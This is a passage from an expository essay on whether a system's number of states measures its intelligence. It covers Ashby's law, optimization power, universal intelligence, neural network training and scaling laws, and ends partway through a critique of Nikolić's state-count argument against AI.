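Ashby's 1961 paper also places a limit on intelligence. Anything that selects appropriately, to a degree better than chance, does so because of information it has received and processed. He adds that machines can be as intelligent as we please, but neither they nor people can be more intelligent than "their powers of receiving and processing information" allow.

Suppose someone draws a card from a deck of 52, and a listener has to name it after receiving a message of k bits. There are 2ᵏ possible messages, and the listener can give only one answer to each, so the listener can name at most 2ᵏ of the 52 cards correctly. Without a message, the listener is right one time in 52. A two-bit message raises the best possible rate to one in 13, and a five-bit message raises it to 32 in 52, or about 62%.

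These rates are maximums, and a listener can fall well short of them, for example by hearing the suit and then naming a card from another suit.

The number of states a system can be in limits how much information it can use. A listener who can be in only four different states after hearing a message can use at most two bits of it. A system's selection beyond chance therefore cannot exceed the information it uses, which in turn cannot exceed the system's variety.

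The period over which one counts the information also matters. A chess program with a stored library of openings may need only a few bits from the board to find a strong move, because it received the rest when somebody built the library. A program with a low rate of input during a game may therefore still play well.

*Ethical Regulators and Super-Ethical Systems*, by W. Ross Ashby's grandson Mick Ashby, explicitly distinguishes variety from intelligence. It lists nine requisites for a regulator that is both effective and ethical, including variety, defined as the range of possible actions, and intelligence, defined as the ability to choose the best of them. The others are truth, predictability, purpose, ethics, influence, integrity and transparency. Mick Ashby says that people have often overstated the law of requisite variety by claiming that the subsystem with the most variety will control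 the whole. His counterexamples are an election decided by who can buy more advertising, and an inflexible and unintelligent robber who improves his chances by carrying a gun.

He also proposes that a regulator's effectiveness is the product of its truth, variety, predictability, intelligence and influence. The formula correctly implies that a regulator with almost none of one of these will fail, however much it has of the others. But he calls it a "pseudo-metric", and calculating with it would be a mistake. In the three-by-three game, giving R a second copy of each column would double the number of its responses without letting it do anything new. R's effectiveness would double under the formula, even though R could already win every game.

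### Optimization power

Selection as Ashby measured it starts with a set of possibilities and ends with a smaller one. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, starts with the result that a system actually reached and asks how hard it would be to do as well by luck. This takes two ingredients besides the result. One is a preference order, which ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best. The other is a baseline, which gives the probability of each outcome if nothing were steering. The optimization power of an outcome x, in bits, is then

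OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x),

where P is the baseline probability. If all outcomes are equally likely, P is just the fraction of them that are at least as good as x. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a later post that compares several such measures, gives the example of reaching the second-best outcome out of eight. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the optimization power is −log₂(2/8) = 2 bits. An outcome in the best millionth is worth about 20 bits.

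Yudkowsky's example is a Toyota Corolla. Almost no arrangement of its atoms would be a vehicle, and most ways of rearranging its parts would make a worse one, so the car counts as highly optimized. It isn't optimal, because some possible cars are faster and safer.

A simple example shows how little this has to do with the number of states. Suppose a dial has 2²⁰ positions, about a million, and the aim is to set it to one particular position, with closer positions better than more distant ones. Under the baseline, all positions are equally likely.

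A noise source with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states sets the dial by entering a random state and converting it to a position. It hits the target about once in a million tries. Half of its results fall in the better half of the dial and score at least one bit, a quarter score at least two bits, and so on, for an average of about 1.4 bits. A source with 2²⁰ states, one for each position, would have the same average.

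The dial can be connected to a controller whose sensor has three readings: too low, too high and on target. The controller moves the dial one step up, moves it one step down or leaves it alone. It has a variety of log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits and no memory, but it reaches the target from every starting position, so its optimization power is 20 bits every time.

This is consistent with Ashby's law, even though a regulator with 1.6 bits of variety has removed 20 bits from the dial. The law has to count the regulator's whole sequence of moves as one response. A dial that starts 500 steps too low gets 500 upward moves, and one that starts 501 steps too low gets 501. Each of the 2²⁰ starting positions gets a different sequence, so the regulator has as many responses as the law requires. A machine can therefore give many more responses over time than it has states at any one moment.

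The controller may need as many as a million moves, but this doesn't affect its optimization power. Tim Tyler, a reader of Yudkowsky's post, objected that if time and resources don't matter, the best algorithm is usually an exhaustive search. Yudkowsky addresses this by distinguishing optimization power from intelligence, which he calls efficient optimization. He suggests measuring intelligence by dividing optimization power by the resources used.

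Yudkowsky brought up this distinction in reply to a senior AI researcher who had suggested measuring an AI system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. He compared this to counting the lines of code that programmers produce, which the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra had said should be counted as lines spent. On this view, memory is a resource that a system uses to get results, so if two systems get equally good results and one needs a thousand times as many states, that one is less intelligent.

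The division is hard to carry out because resources come in different kinds. A better controller for the dial would go to the middle first, then move by a quarter of the range, then an eighth, and arrive in about 20 moves. It has to remember which of about 20 step sizes comes next, so it needs more states than the simple controller. It scores better by a factor of tens of thousands if we divide by the number of moves, but worse if we divide by the number of states. Yudkowsky does not say how to weigh moves against states. The example also shows that extra states can be very useful, since a handful of them saves nearly a million moves here.

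### Easy targets in large spaces

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, raised a more serious objection in the comments on the same post. A tiny target in an enormous space can be easy to hit if the space has a simple structure, such as a smooth slope leading to the target, while a much larger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find without such structure. If the dial had 2¹⁰⁰⁰ positions, the halving controller would hit its target in about 1,000 moves and score 1,000 bits. Legg said a simple algorithm on modest hardware could get massive scores this way but clearly wouldn't be a "powerful mind".

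Yudkowsky replied that Legg was conflating the difficulty of a problem, the optimization power exerted in solving it and the intelligence used. A transhuman programmer might find writing a strong chess program as easy as we find computing a simple sequence of numbers, but that would not make the program play any worse. In the follow-up post *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), he added that people tend to be impressed by the writing of a program but not by its later successes. They count Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, as a single achievement by its programmers, although it has to find new good moves in every game.

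The reply explains why a problem can feel easy and still involve many bits. But it also concedes Legg's main point, because Yudkowsky had introduced the measure to quantify the power of a mind, and the halving controller's 1,000 bits don't do that. A score in bits measures how special a result is within one space of outcomes. Scores within the same space can be compared, but 1,000 bits on a dial are not meaningfully more than 100 bits at chess. Yudkowsky's full definition of intelligence is "efficient cross-domain optimization", and a controller that can only turn a dial is not cross-domain.

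### Optimizing systems

Optimization power is calculated from where a system ended up, which may have been a matter of luck. A noise source that happens to hit the target gets the full 20 bits for that try. In *The Ground of Optimization* (2020), the AI safety researcher Alex Flint rules out such lucky hits with a definition that depends on what would have happened from other starting points. He defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much larger set, which he calls the basin of attraction, and that keeps doing so if disturbed along the way.

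The dial and its simple controller meet this definition. The basin has 2²⁰ positions and the target set has one. If somebody knocks the dial when it is halfway there, the controller still brings it to the target. A motor that always makes exactly 500 upward steps does not meet the definition. It reaches the target from only one starting position, and in that case its optimization power is also 20 bits. If it is knocked ten positions on the way, it ends ten positions off. The noise source also fails, because it doesn't tend toward any particular position.

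Flint's definition applies to a whole system and doesn't require any part of it to be an agent. A ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl is an optimizing system, although nothing in it senses or chooses. A satellite in orbit isn't one, because it doesn't return to its old orbit after a push.

*Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, a 2021 post by John Wentworth, describes optimization, as Flint and Yudkowsky both understand it, as pushing the world from any of a large number of states into a small set of states. Optimization in this sense reduces variety, and its amount depends on how many states the world loses, not on how many the optimizer has.

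The definition doesn't require anybody to want the target, so the thermostat that holds the bath at a scalding 50°C also counts as an optimizing system. Distinguishing it from a useful system still requires a preference ordering from outside the definition.

### Universal intelligence

Neither account says how to combine performance on different tasks into one figure. Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter had done that in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which defines the intelligence of an agent π as

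Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a very large class.

An agent here is any rule, deterministic or random, for choosing actions based on everything that has happened so far. An environment is any computable rule that responds to the actions with observations and rewards, with a total reward of at most 1. V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of agent π in environment μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment to a chosen general-purpose computer, called the reference machine. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's gets about a thousandth of the weight.

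Υ(π) is therefore a weighted sum of how well the agent does across all these environments. It doesn't include the agent's internal states, so two programs that act identically have the same score, even if one contains a billion bits of memory that it never uses. Unlike Yudkowsky's measure of intelligence, Υ(π) doesn't penalize agents for using more resources.

A toy version with three environments shows how the sum works. In each, the agent repeatedly presses a left or a right button. One environment rewards left presses, another rewards right presses, and the third rewards whichever button a secret coin toss selected just before the press. For illustration, suppose their shortest programs have 2, 3 and 5 bits, so their weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. V is the share of the available reward that the agent gets in the long run.

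An agent that presses at random gets half the reward in each environment and scores ½ × (1/4 + 1/8 + 1/32) = 0.20. Its score is the same whether its randomness comes from a coin or from a device with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states. A second agent, which always presses left, gets all the reward in the first environment, none in the second and half in the third, and scores 0.27. A third agent repeats its last press if that brought a reward and changes buttons if it did not. This agent has only two states, but it quickly settles on the right button in the first two environments and scores 0.39.

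| Agent | States | Score | Score if "left" and "right" swap weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses at random | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Always presses left | 1 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Repeats what worked | 2 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

In other environments an agent needs many states. Suppose one of them displays 20 random binary digits, clears the screen and rewards the agent for repeating them. An agent that can't write anything down has to be in a different state for each string, so it needs at least 2²⁰ states to succeed every time, and with half as many it can succeed at most half the time. The full sum includes environments of this kind with strings of every length, so no agent with a fixed number of states can succeed every time in all of them. As with Ashby's law, the number of states limits the best possible score but doesn't determine the actual score.

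### What depends on the baseline

Someone has to make choices before using any of these measures: a set of possibilities and a goal for Ashby's, a baseline and a preference order for Yudkowsky's, and a reference machine for Legg and Hutter's. A defender of the state count might say that it is at least objective.

The choices make a large difference. Setting the dial counted as 20 bits because the baseline made all its positions equally likely. If the dial were already on target 90% of the time without a controller, the same result would count as −log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.15 bits. A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that finding the right default probabilities is "the entire problem". Getting a taco is harder in a desert than in Berkeley, but to say how much harder, we would need to know most of what we wanted to learn from the measure.

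However, the baseline cannot reverse the ranking of two definite outcomes. If x is better than y, then every outcome at least as good as x is also at least as good as y. Getting an outcome at least as good as x therefore can't be more probable than getting one at least as good as y under any baseline, so x never has less optimization power than y.

For gambles, however, the baseline can change which system scores higher. Suppose one system always reaches the middle of three outcomes, while another reaches the best half the time and the worst half the time. If the baseline makes all three outcomes equally likely, the first system scores 0.58 bits and the second averages 0.79. If the baseline gives the worst outcome a probability of 80% and each of the others 10%, the first scores 2.32 bits and the second averages 1.66.

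Part of the problem is that a preference order ranks outcomes without measuring how much better one is than another. Reaching the second-best of eight outcomes counts as two bits of optimization, whether that outcome is almost as good as the best or almost as bad as the worst. Wentworth's version uses numerical utilities instead. It gives better outcomes shorter codes and measures optimization by how short the result's code is. An outcome with utility u has a code of C − u bits, where C is the same for every outcome. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that one extra bit of optimization is then just one extra unit of utility. Since the units of utility are arbitrary, doubling all the utilities would double the number of extra bits without any change in the system.

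The preference order can also be abused by choosing it after the result is known. If someone tosses a coin 30 times and then declares that the resulting string was the goal, the coin counts as having 30 bits of optimization power. *Measuring Optimization Power* deals with this by requiring that talk of goals make the description of events shorter overall. Specifying the supposed goal takes 30 bits, as many as writing down the string, so the description gets no shorter. A goal that predicts many separate results passes the test. For example, "It moves the dial to position 700,000" is a short statement that correctly predicts the outcome of every run.

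The reference machine matters in the same way as the baseline. In the last column of the table, a different machine makes the environment that rewards right presses the simpler one, and the agent that always presses left drops from second place to last. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that for any computable agent, there is a reference machine on which it scores almost the maximum. An absolute score therefore means little until somebody has justified the choice of machine.

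None of this makes the number of states a better measure of capability. The count also depends on a choice, since an observer has to decide which states to tell apart, as with the semaphore whose arms look alike from a distance. Choosing a baseline or a reference machine doesn't link the number of states to results either. By the same theorem, one could pick a machine on which the random presser with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states scores almost the maximum, or one on which the agent with one state does.

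A goal can create such a link if it rewards unpredictability, as in hide-and-seek. Someone who wants an unguessable key should prefer a random source with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ equally likely states to one with 2²⁰, because an attacker could quickly try all of the roughly one million keys from the smaller source.

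## State counts and capability in neural networks

A neural network consists of simple units joined by weighted connections. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next. Training changes their values until the network's outputs fit a set of examples, but it doesn't change how many parameters there are or which values each can take. A network with random parameter values therefore has as many possible settings as the same network after training, although only the trained one can do its task.

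### One network before and after training

A very small network has few enough states to count. Suppose a network has two on-off inputs, two hidden units that read the inputs, and one output unit that reads the hidden units. Each of the three units has two weights and a bias, a constant added to its weighted inputs, and switches on if the total is above zero. If each of these nine parameters can be −1, 0 or 1, the network has 3⁹ = 19,683 possible settings, or 14.3 bits.

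The task is "exclusive or", in which the output should be on when exactly one of the two inputs is on. Ten of the 19,683 settings compute this correctly. In one of them, the first hidden unit comes on when only the first input is on, the second comes on when only the second input is on, and the output comes on when either hidden unit does. A setting chosen at random has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being one of the ten. Training that ends at one of them is a selection of 10.9 bits in Ashby's sense, but it leaves the number of possible settings at 19,683.

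Most of those settings are also redundant. There are only 16 ways to answer yes or no to each of the four possible inputs, so the network has at most 16 different behaviours.

One could instead count the states the network passes through in use, when its parameters are fixed and only its units switch on and off. The two hidden units have four joint states. The solution just described uses three of them, because both hidden units stay off when the inputs are equal. A network whose hidden units copy the inputs uses all four, but no setting of its output unit computes exclusive or.

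The same comparison works for a network that can recognize pictures. The smallest network in one experiment from *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) has 2,352 inputs, 512 hidden units and 10 outputs. It has 2,352 × 512 + 512 weights and biases for the hidden units and 512 × 10 + 10 for the outputs, or 1,209,866 parameters in total. At 32 bits per parameter, its settings have a variety of 38.7 million bits. Before training, it classifies about 10% of pictures correctly, the same as guessing among the ten classes. Training raises this to 50.5% and leaves the variety unchanged.

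### Memorizing random labels

Zhang and colleagues wanted to know why large networks do well on pictures they have never seen. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small photographs for training and 10,000 for testing, each labelled with one of ten classes such as "frog" or "ship". They trained several networks with the correct labels, and then again after replacing every training label with a random one. The networks and the training procedure stayed the same.

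| Network | Parameters | Random labels: training images fitted | Random labels: test images right | Correct labels: test images right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1,649,402 | 100% | 9.8% | 85.8% |
| AlexNet (small version) | 1,387,786 | 99.8% | 9.9% | 76.1% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 | 1,735,178 | 100% | 10.5% | 52.4% |
| One hidden layer of 512 | 1,209,866 | 99.3% | 10.6% | 50.5% |

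All four networks could memorize nearly all of the random labels, but this did not help them classify new images. Inception fitted every training image whether the labels were correct or random, but its test accuracy was 86% with correct labels and 10% with random ones. The network with the most parameters came third in test accuracy with correct labels, 33 percentage points behind Inception. Inception and AlexNet apply the same small filters across the whole image, which suits photographs because moving an object slightly doesn't change what it is.

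All of these networks had ample capacity. Fifty thousand random labels from ten classes contain about 166,000 bits, and Inception's parameters take up 52.8 million bits. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a simple network with 2n + d parameters can reproduce any labelling of n examples described by d numbers each. For this dataset, that is 2 × 50,000 + 2,352 = 102,352 parameters, a sixteenth as many as Inception has. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, a bigger version of Inception fitted 95% of about a million random labels from 1,000 classes.

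The selection comes partly from the labels. Whether the labels are correct or random, training adjusts the network's settings to reproduce the 50,000 given answers, but only correct answers are related to the right answers for new photographs. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set, but their test accuracy fell steadily as the share of random labels rose.

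However, the labels can't be the whole explanation, because a network that can memorize anything could also fit all the correct training labels and be wrong about most new pictures. Training tends to avoid parameter settings that do this. The traditional explanation was regularization, which means discouraging complicated fits, for example by penalizing them. But adding one common form of it to Inception raised test accuracy only from 85.75% to 86.03%. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats this as a puzzle, because networks that can fit random labels generalize well even though they are not limited to simple rules.

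A later paper, *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), took networks that had already memorized random labels and trained them further on new images. The earlier training sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. The first layers adapt to real patterns in the photographs, which can help, but the later layers specialize in the arbitrary labels, which can hurt.

### Good subnetworks in random networks

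If a random network is large enough, some part of it will probably do the task already. Suppose the exclusive-or network has 100 hidden units instead of two, all with fixed random parameters. A pair of hidden units works if some setting of the output unit computes exclusive or from those two alone. The chance of having at least one working pair rises from 1.4% with two hidden units to above 99.99% with 100, where on average 68 of the 4,950 pairs work. A pair picked at random from the larger network still has only a 1.4% chance of working.

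In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) filled Wide ResNet-50, an image network with 69 million parameters, with random weights and never changed them. They gave each weight a score, and the network used only the 30% of weights with the highest scores in each layer. After each batch of labelled images, the algorithm raised the scores of weights that would have reduced the error and lowered the scores of the others.

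The resulting subnetwork had 20.6 million weights and classified 73.3% of ImageNet test pictures correctly, the same share as ResNet-34, a conventionally trained network with 21.8 million parameters. When nearly all the random weights were kept, the output was random.

The network is therefore trained even though its weights are not. Labelled pictures guide the choice of which 30% of the 69 million weights to keep, just as they guide ordinary training, and there are roughly 2 to the power of 61 million possible subnetworks. In the version that scored 73.3%, all the random weights in a layer had the same size and differed only in sign. The algorithm in effect decided which connections to keep and which to set to zero.

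The experiment also shows that a good search method finds better subnetworks when it has more to choose from. In tests on CIFAR-10, Ramanujan and colleagues made the random network wider while holding the number of weights in the subnetwork fixed, and accuracy rose. Malach and colleagues later proved, in 2020, that a large enough random network almost certainly contains a subnetwork that approximates any given network of limited size. Pensia and colleagues showed the same year that the random network needs to be wider than the target network only by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the target's size. Both proofs show only that a good subnetwork exists, so finding it still requires a search.

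### Random reservoirs

Reservoir computing, which Jaeger and, independently, Maass and colleagues introduced in the early 2000s, leaves even more of the network random. An input signal feeds into a fixed random network with internal loops, called the reservoir. The loops make each unit's activity depend on a different mixture of recent inputs. Training sets only the readout, a weighted sum of the units' activities, usually by least squares.

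In 2004, Jaeger and Haas used a reservoir of 1,000 units to predict a standard chaotic time series, and reported errors 2,400 times smaller than those of earlier methods. The same reservoir with random readout weights would not have predicted the series. The designer also does some of the selection by setting the strength of the random connections. If they are too weak, the reservoir loses the effect of its inputs almost at once, and if they are too strong, its own activity can mask that effect.

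Later work showed that the random network is not always necessary. Gauthier and colleagues (2021) replaced it with a short list of recent measurements and their products. For the Lorenz system, a chaotic model with three variables, they used the six values from two points in time, the 21 products of pairs of those values (including squares), and a constant. A readout trained on these 28 well-chosen quantities predicted the system about as well as much larger reservoirs had. The reservoirs' many states had been useful because they gave the readout quantities to combine.

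### What scaling laws measure

In all these experiments, the networks had more capacity than their tasks needed. When a task needs more capacity, larger networks usually do better, and for language models the improvement is regular enough to predict.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. This is closely related to entropy, since it measures how uncertain the text remains for someone who relies on the model's predictions. Researchers usually take natural logarithms here, so one unit of loss is 1.44 bits. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts the loss from the size of the model and the amount of training. Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, published this one in 2022:

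L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is the part of the loss that no amount of scaling removes. Doubling N with D fixed shrinks the second term by 21%.

More parameters always lower the predicted loss if the amount of data is the same, but models often train on different amounts. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 1.99. Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their findings, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 = 1.94. Chinchilla beat Gopher on most benchmarks with a quarter of the parameters and about the same computation.

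Loss measures how well a model predicts text, so relating it to performance on tasks takes a further step. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single capability scale using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve that depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, and they estimated all the capabilities and difficulties together. They estimated the capability of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 at 1.60 and that of GPT-5 at 2.65. A single number leaves out some differences between models. Claude models, for example, were better at coding and worse with images than their overall capability predicted.

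Ho and colleagues then looked at Meta's LLaMA families, because the models in each family share a training recipe. Within these families, capability rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The LLaMA 2 models all trained on two trillion tokens, so ten times the parameters took about ten times the compute. At the fitted slope, that corresponds to a gain of 0.46 points, nearly half the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. This is good evidence that training can turn parameters into capability.

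### How the relation shifts

The size of model needed for a given capability depends on the methods of the time. Ho and colleagues write the capability C of a model as

C = k log F + b,

where F is the training compute, k is the slope within a family and b represents the quality of the methods. With their average slope of 0.168, getting from GPT-4 to GPT-5 through compute alone would take about 500 times as much of it. But b rose by about 0.3 a year among leading models. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a fixed capability falls about sixfold each year, or 36-fold in two years.

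The sixfold figure is very uncertain. The three LLaMA families give central estimates of 4, 5 and 20, and the full range is from 1 to 50. The calculation also assumes that better methods help small and large training runs equally. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements do little or nothing in small runs and help more as compute grows. But requirements were already falling in the 2010s. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that training a network to match the original AlexNet took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012.

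Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, including some that were the most capable at the time, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The largest models may well have used more, as Vladimir Nesov notes in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Still, some Californian and New York rules for frontier models begin to apply at 10²⁶ operations, and models near the frontier can now fall below that threshold.

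The figures come from a post by Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, who also published the loss of successive Claude models. That loss describes a model after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. It leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows, in which the model practises tasks such as solving science problems and writing code, and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives these figures for OpenAI's models, with scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index that grew out of the work of Ho and colleagues:

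| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points more than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points less. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes GPT-4.5's low loss to its larger size. o3 had more reinforcement learning, which made it better at the tasks. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly identical losses but different scores, at 130, 133 and 140.

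Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Radar Digital reports that measured capabilities haven't accelerated nearly as much. So within a few years, the loss that models reach with a given number of parameters has changed, and so has the capability that comes with a given loss.

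### When parameter count is a usable proxy

In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) measured capability per parameter. They trained a series of small reference models and used them to estimate how many parameters a reference model would need to match a given model's benchmark results. The given model's "capability density" is that number divided by its actual parameter count. A model with 2 billion parameters that performs as well as a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3. Among 29 open models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. MiniCPM, with 2.4 billion parameters, roughly matched Mistral-7B four months after Mistral-7B was released.

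Some of that growth comes from longer training. The reference models in the calculation train on one trillion tokens, and newer small models often train on many more. By Hoffmann's formula, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens has the same loss as a 61-billion-parameter model trained on one trillion, so the smaller model would have a density of nearly nine without any improvement in method. A model trained on material resembling the benchmark tests will look denser than it is.

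A model can work out the answer to an arithmetic problem, but it has to store obscure facts, such as the year in which a minor museum opened. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 open models, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity. The share of correct answers rose with the logarithm of the parameter count, which explained 91% of the variation between models. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. If factual knowledge per parameter had grown at the rate Xiao and colleagues found for benchmark performance, accuracy at a given size would have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. The measured trend was 0.13 points a month, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

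Li cites estimates of two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Storing a founding year that could be any of about 500 years takes about 9 bits, so at two bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters could store at most about 220 million such years. Whether the model stores any of them depends on its training data. Even for factual knowledge, size is a rough proxy. When Li used the relation in reverse to estimate a model's size from its answers, the 90% interval ran from a third of the estimate to three times the estimate.

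The choice of which parameters to count also matters. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a small part of the network. Li found that the total number of parameters explained 67% of the variation in factual knowledge among such models, while the number active for each token explained 41%. That makes sense if a model can store a fact in a part of the network that it rarely uses.

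The number of possible settings is a worse proxy for capability than the number of parameters. Developers often store a finished model's weights less precisely to save memory. In 2022, Frantar and colleagues cut the weights of models with up to 175 billion parameters from 16 bits to 3 or 4, with almost no loss of accuracy. At 4 bits, the number of possible settings of the largest model falls from 2^(2.8 trillion) to 2^(0.7 trillion), while the number of parameters stays the same.

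Parameter count is a fair guide for comparing models from the same family or for roughly estimating how many obscure facts a model could have stored, but a poor one for comparing reasoning or coding ability across generations or between models with different amounts of reinforcement learning. At the rate Xiao and colleagues measured, a model a tenth the size of today's best open model would match that model's benchmark results in about 11 months.

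## The argument that AI has too few states to be intelligent

Capability per parameter has risen quickly, but there could be a level of intelligence that no network of practical size can reach. Danko Nikolić, a neuroscientist then at the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research, argued in 2015 that no network of practical size can reach human intelligence if it learns in the usual way. *Exploring Core and Periphery Precepts in Biological and Artificial Intelligence* (Shadab, Cody and colleagues, 2025) still cites the argument among recent applications of Ashby's law.

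### Levels of adaptation

Nikolić classifies adaptive systems by how many levels of policies they have. He uses "policy" as in reinforcement learning, to mean a set of rules for choosing actions. A thermostat has one policy, which it cannot change. A neural network with a learning algorithm has two levels, because the algorithm is itself a policy whose actions change the network. Nikolić calls such a system a T₂-agent.

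Nikolić classifies people as T₃-agents. In his account, slow processes that start from the genes and continue through years of development set the rules by which neurons adapt. These rules adjust the network to the situation in less than a second, and the adjusted network produces behaviour. Nikolić had already argued in *Practopoiesis* (2014) that two levels, the slow change of connections and the activity of neurons, cannot explain human mental abilities. In the 2015 paper, he tries to show this with numbers.

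### What a brain offers and what life demands

To apply Ashby's law as he reads it, Nikolić needs to know how many states a two-level brain has and how many life requires. The first number must be at least as large as the second.

To leave learning out of the first figure, Nikolić considers H.M., a patient who could no longer form long-term memories after brain surgery but could still converse, read and watch a film. He asks how many situations H.M. could tell apart and respond to meaningfully using only what he already knew. Nikolić assumes that such knowledge is stored in the synapses, the connections between neurons. A brain with 100 billion neurons and 1,000 synapses per neuron has 10¹⁴ synapses. Each stores 4.6 bits, which corresponds to 24 distinguishable strengths, so together they hold 4.6 × 10¹⁴ bits or, as he also puts it, about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ different states.

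These inputs are rough. *The scale of the brain vs machine learning* (Beren, 2022) gives a figure of 86 billion neurons, and one common estimate puts 1.5 × 10¹⁴ synapses in the cerebral cortex alone. Bartol and colleagues inferred the 4.6 bits from how precisely synapses vary in size in a small piece of rat hippocampus. But a tenfold error in the total would not affect the argument, because the second figure is so much larger.

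For that figure, Nikolić starts with language. He assumes that an educated English speaker knows 15,000 words, including 8,250 nouns, 3,000 verbs and 3,000 adjectives. These can form 8,250 × 3,000 × 8,250, or about 2 × 10¹¹, sentences of the form noun, verb, noun, which is far fewer than the number of states available to the brain. Adding an adjective before each noun gives about 2 × 10¹⁸ five-word sentences. A two-level brain therefore couldn't even tell most pairs of them apart, although people do so easily.

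He concedes that most random sentences, such as "Our insult prices the flame," are probably meaningless. If fewer than about one in 800 were meaningful, his 2.4 × 10¹⁵ states would be enough for all the meaningful five-word sentences. But he points out that many longer sentences are meaningful too. He also makes a second estimate, based on vision. Experiments suggest that people can hold about four objects in visual working memory. If each can belong to any of 10,000 familiar categories, there are 10¹⁶ combinations, and far more if the objects also vary in size, colour and shape.

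Nikolić concludes that a T₂-agent of reasonable size cannot reach human intelligence. His calculation assumes that the system already uses its memory perfectly, so he predicts that no new algorithm or network architecture could bring a two-level system to that level, and that researchers will have to look beyond deep learning. He proposes adding a third level. If a store of concepts with 10¹² states can rapidly readjust a network in which 10¹⁰ states can be changed this way, the combination has 10¹² × 10¹⁰ = 10²² states.

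### What the count leaves out

A system can produce any number of states by generating noise, but Nikolić recognizes that this would not make it intelligent. He counts only states that reflect knowledge of the world, and he cites Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem of 1970, which he takes to mean that a regulator succeeds only if it is a good model of what it regulates. His argument therefore avoids an objection that most people who apply the law of requisite variety to AI do not, which is that a fencer who moves at random has as much variety as a skilled one.

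But he then treats the size of the memory as a limit on how many inputs the system can answer differently, which is a separate quantity. Much of the information in an informed response comes from the input. A program that repeats whatever someone types responds differently to every five-word sentence, with almost no stored knowledge. It doesn't understand any of those sentences. Understanding requires stored knowledge, but how much depends on how the system uses it.

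### Multiplying and adding

The figure of 2.4 × 10¹⁵ comes from multiplying 24 possible strengths by 10¹⁴ synapses. This gives the number of ways to pick one synapse and one strength for it, not the number of states of the brain. Two independent synapses have 24 × 24 = 576 joint states, and 10¹⁴ independent synapses have 24^(10¹⁴), a number with about 138 trillion digits.

The advantage of the third level comes entirely from a change of rule. Nikolić adds the states of synapses, but when he combines two levels he correctly multiplies, 10¹² by 10¹⁰. If he had added the levels too, the three-level brain would have had about 10¹² states, fewer than the two-level one. Multiplying the states of sixteen synapses would have been enough to pass 10²².

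The five-word sentences are not much of a burden either. Telling 2 × 10¹⁸ things apart takes log₂(1.84 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 61 bits. Even a wasteful code that spells out each word separately, with 14 bits for a noun and 12 for a verb or adjective, needs only 64. The same conversion works for his other estimates:

| To be told apart | Nikolić's number | Bits | Synapses with that many joint states |
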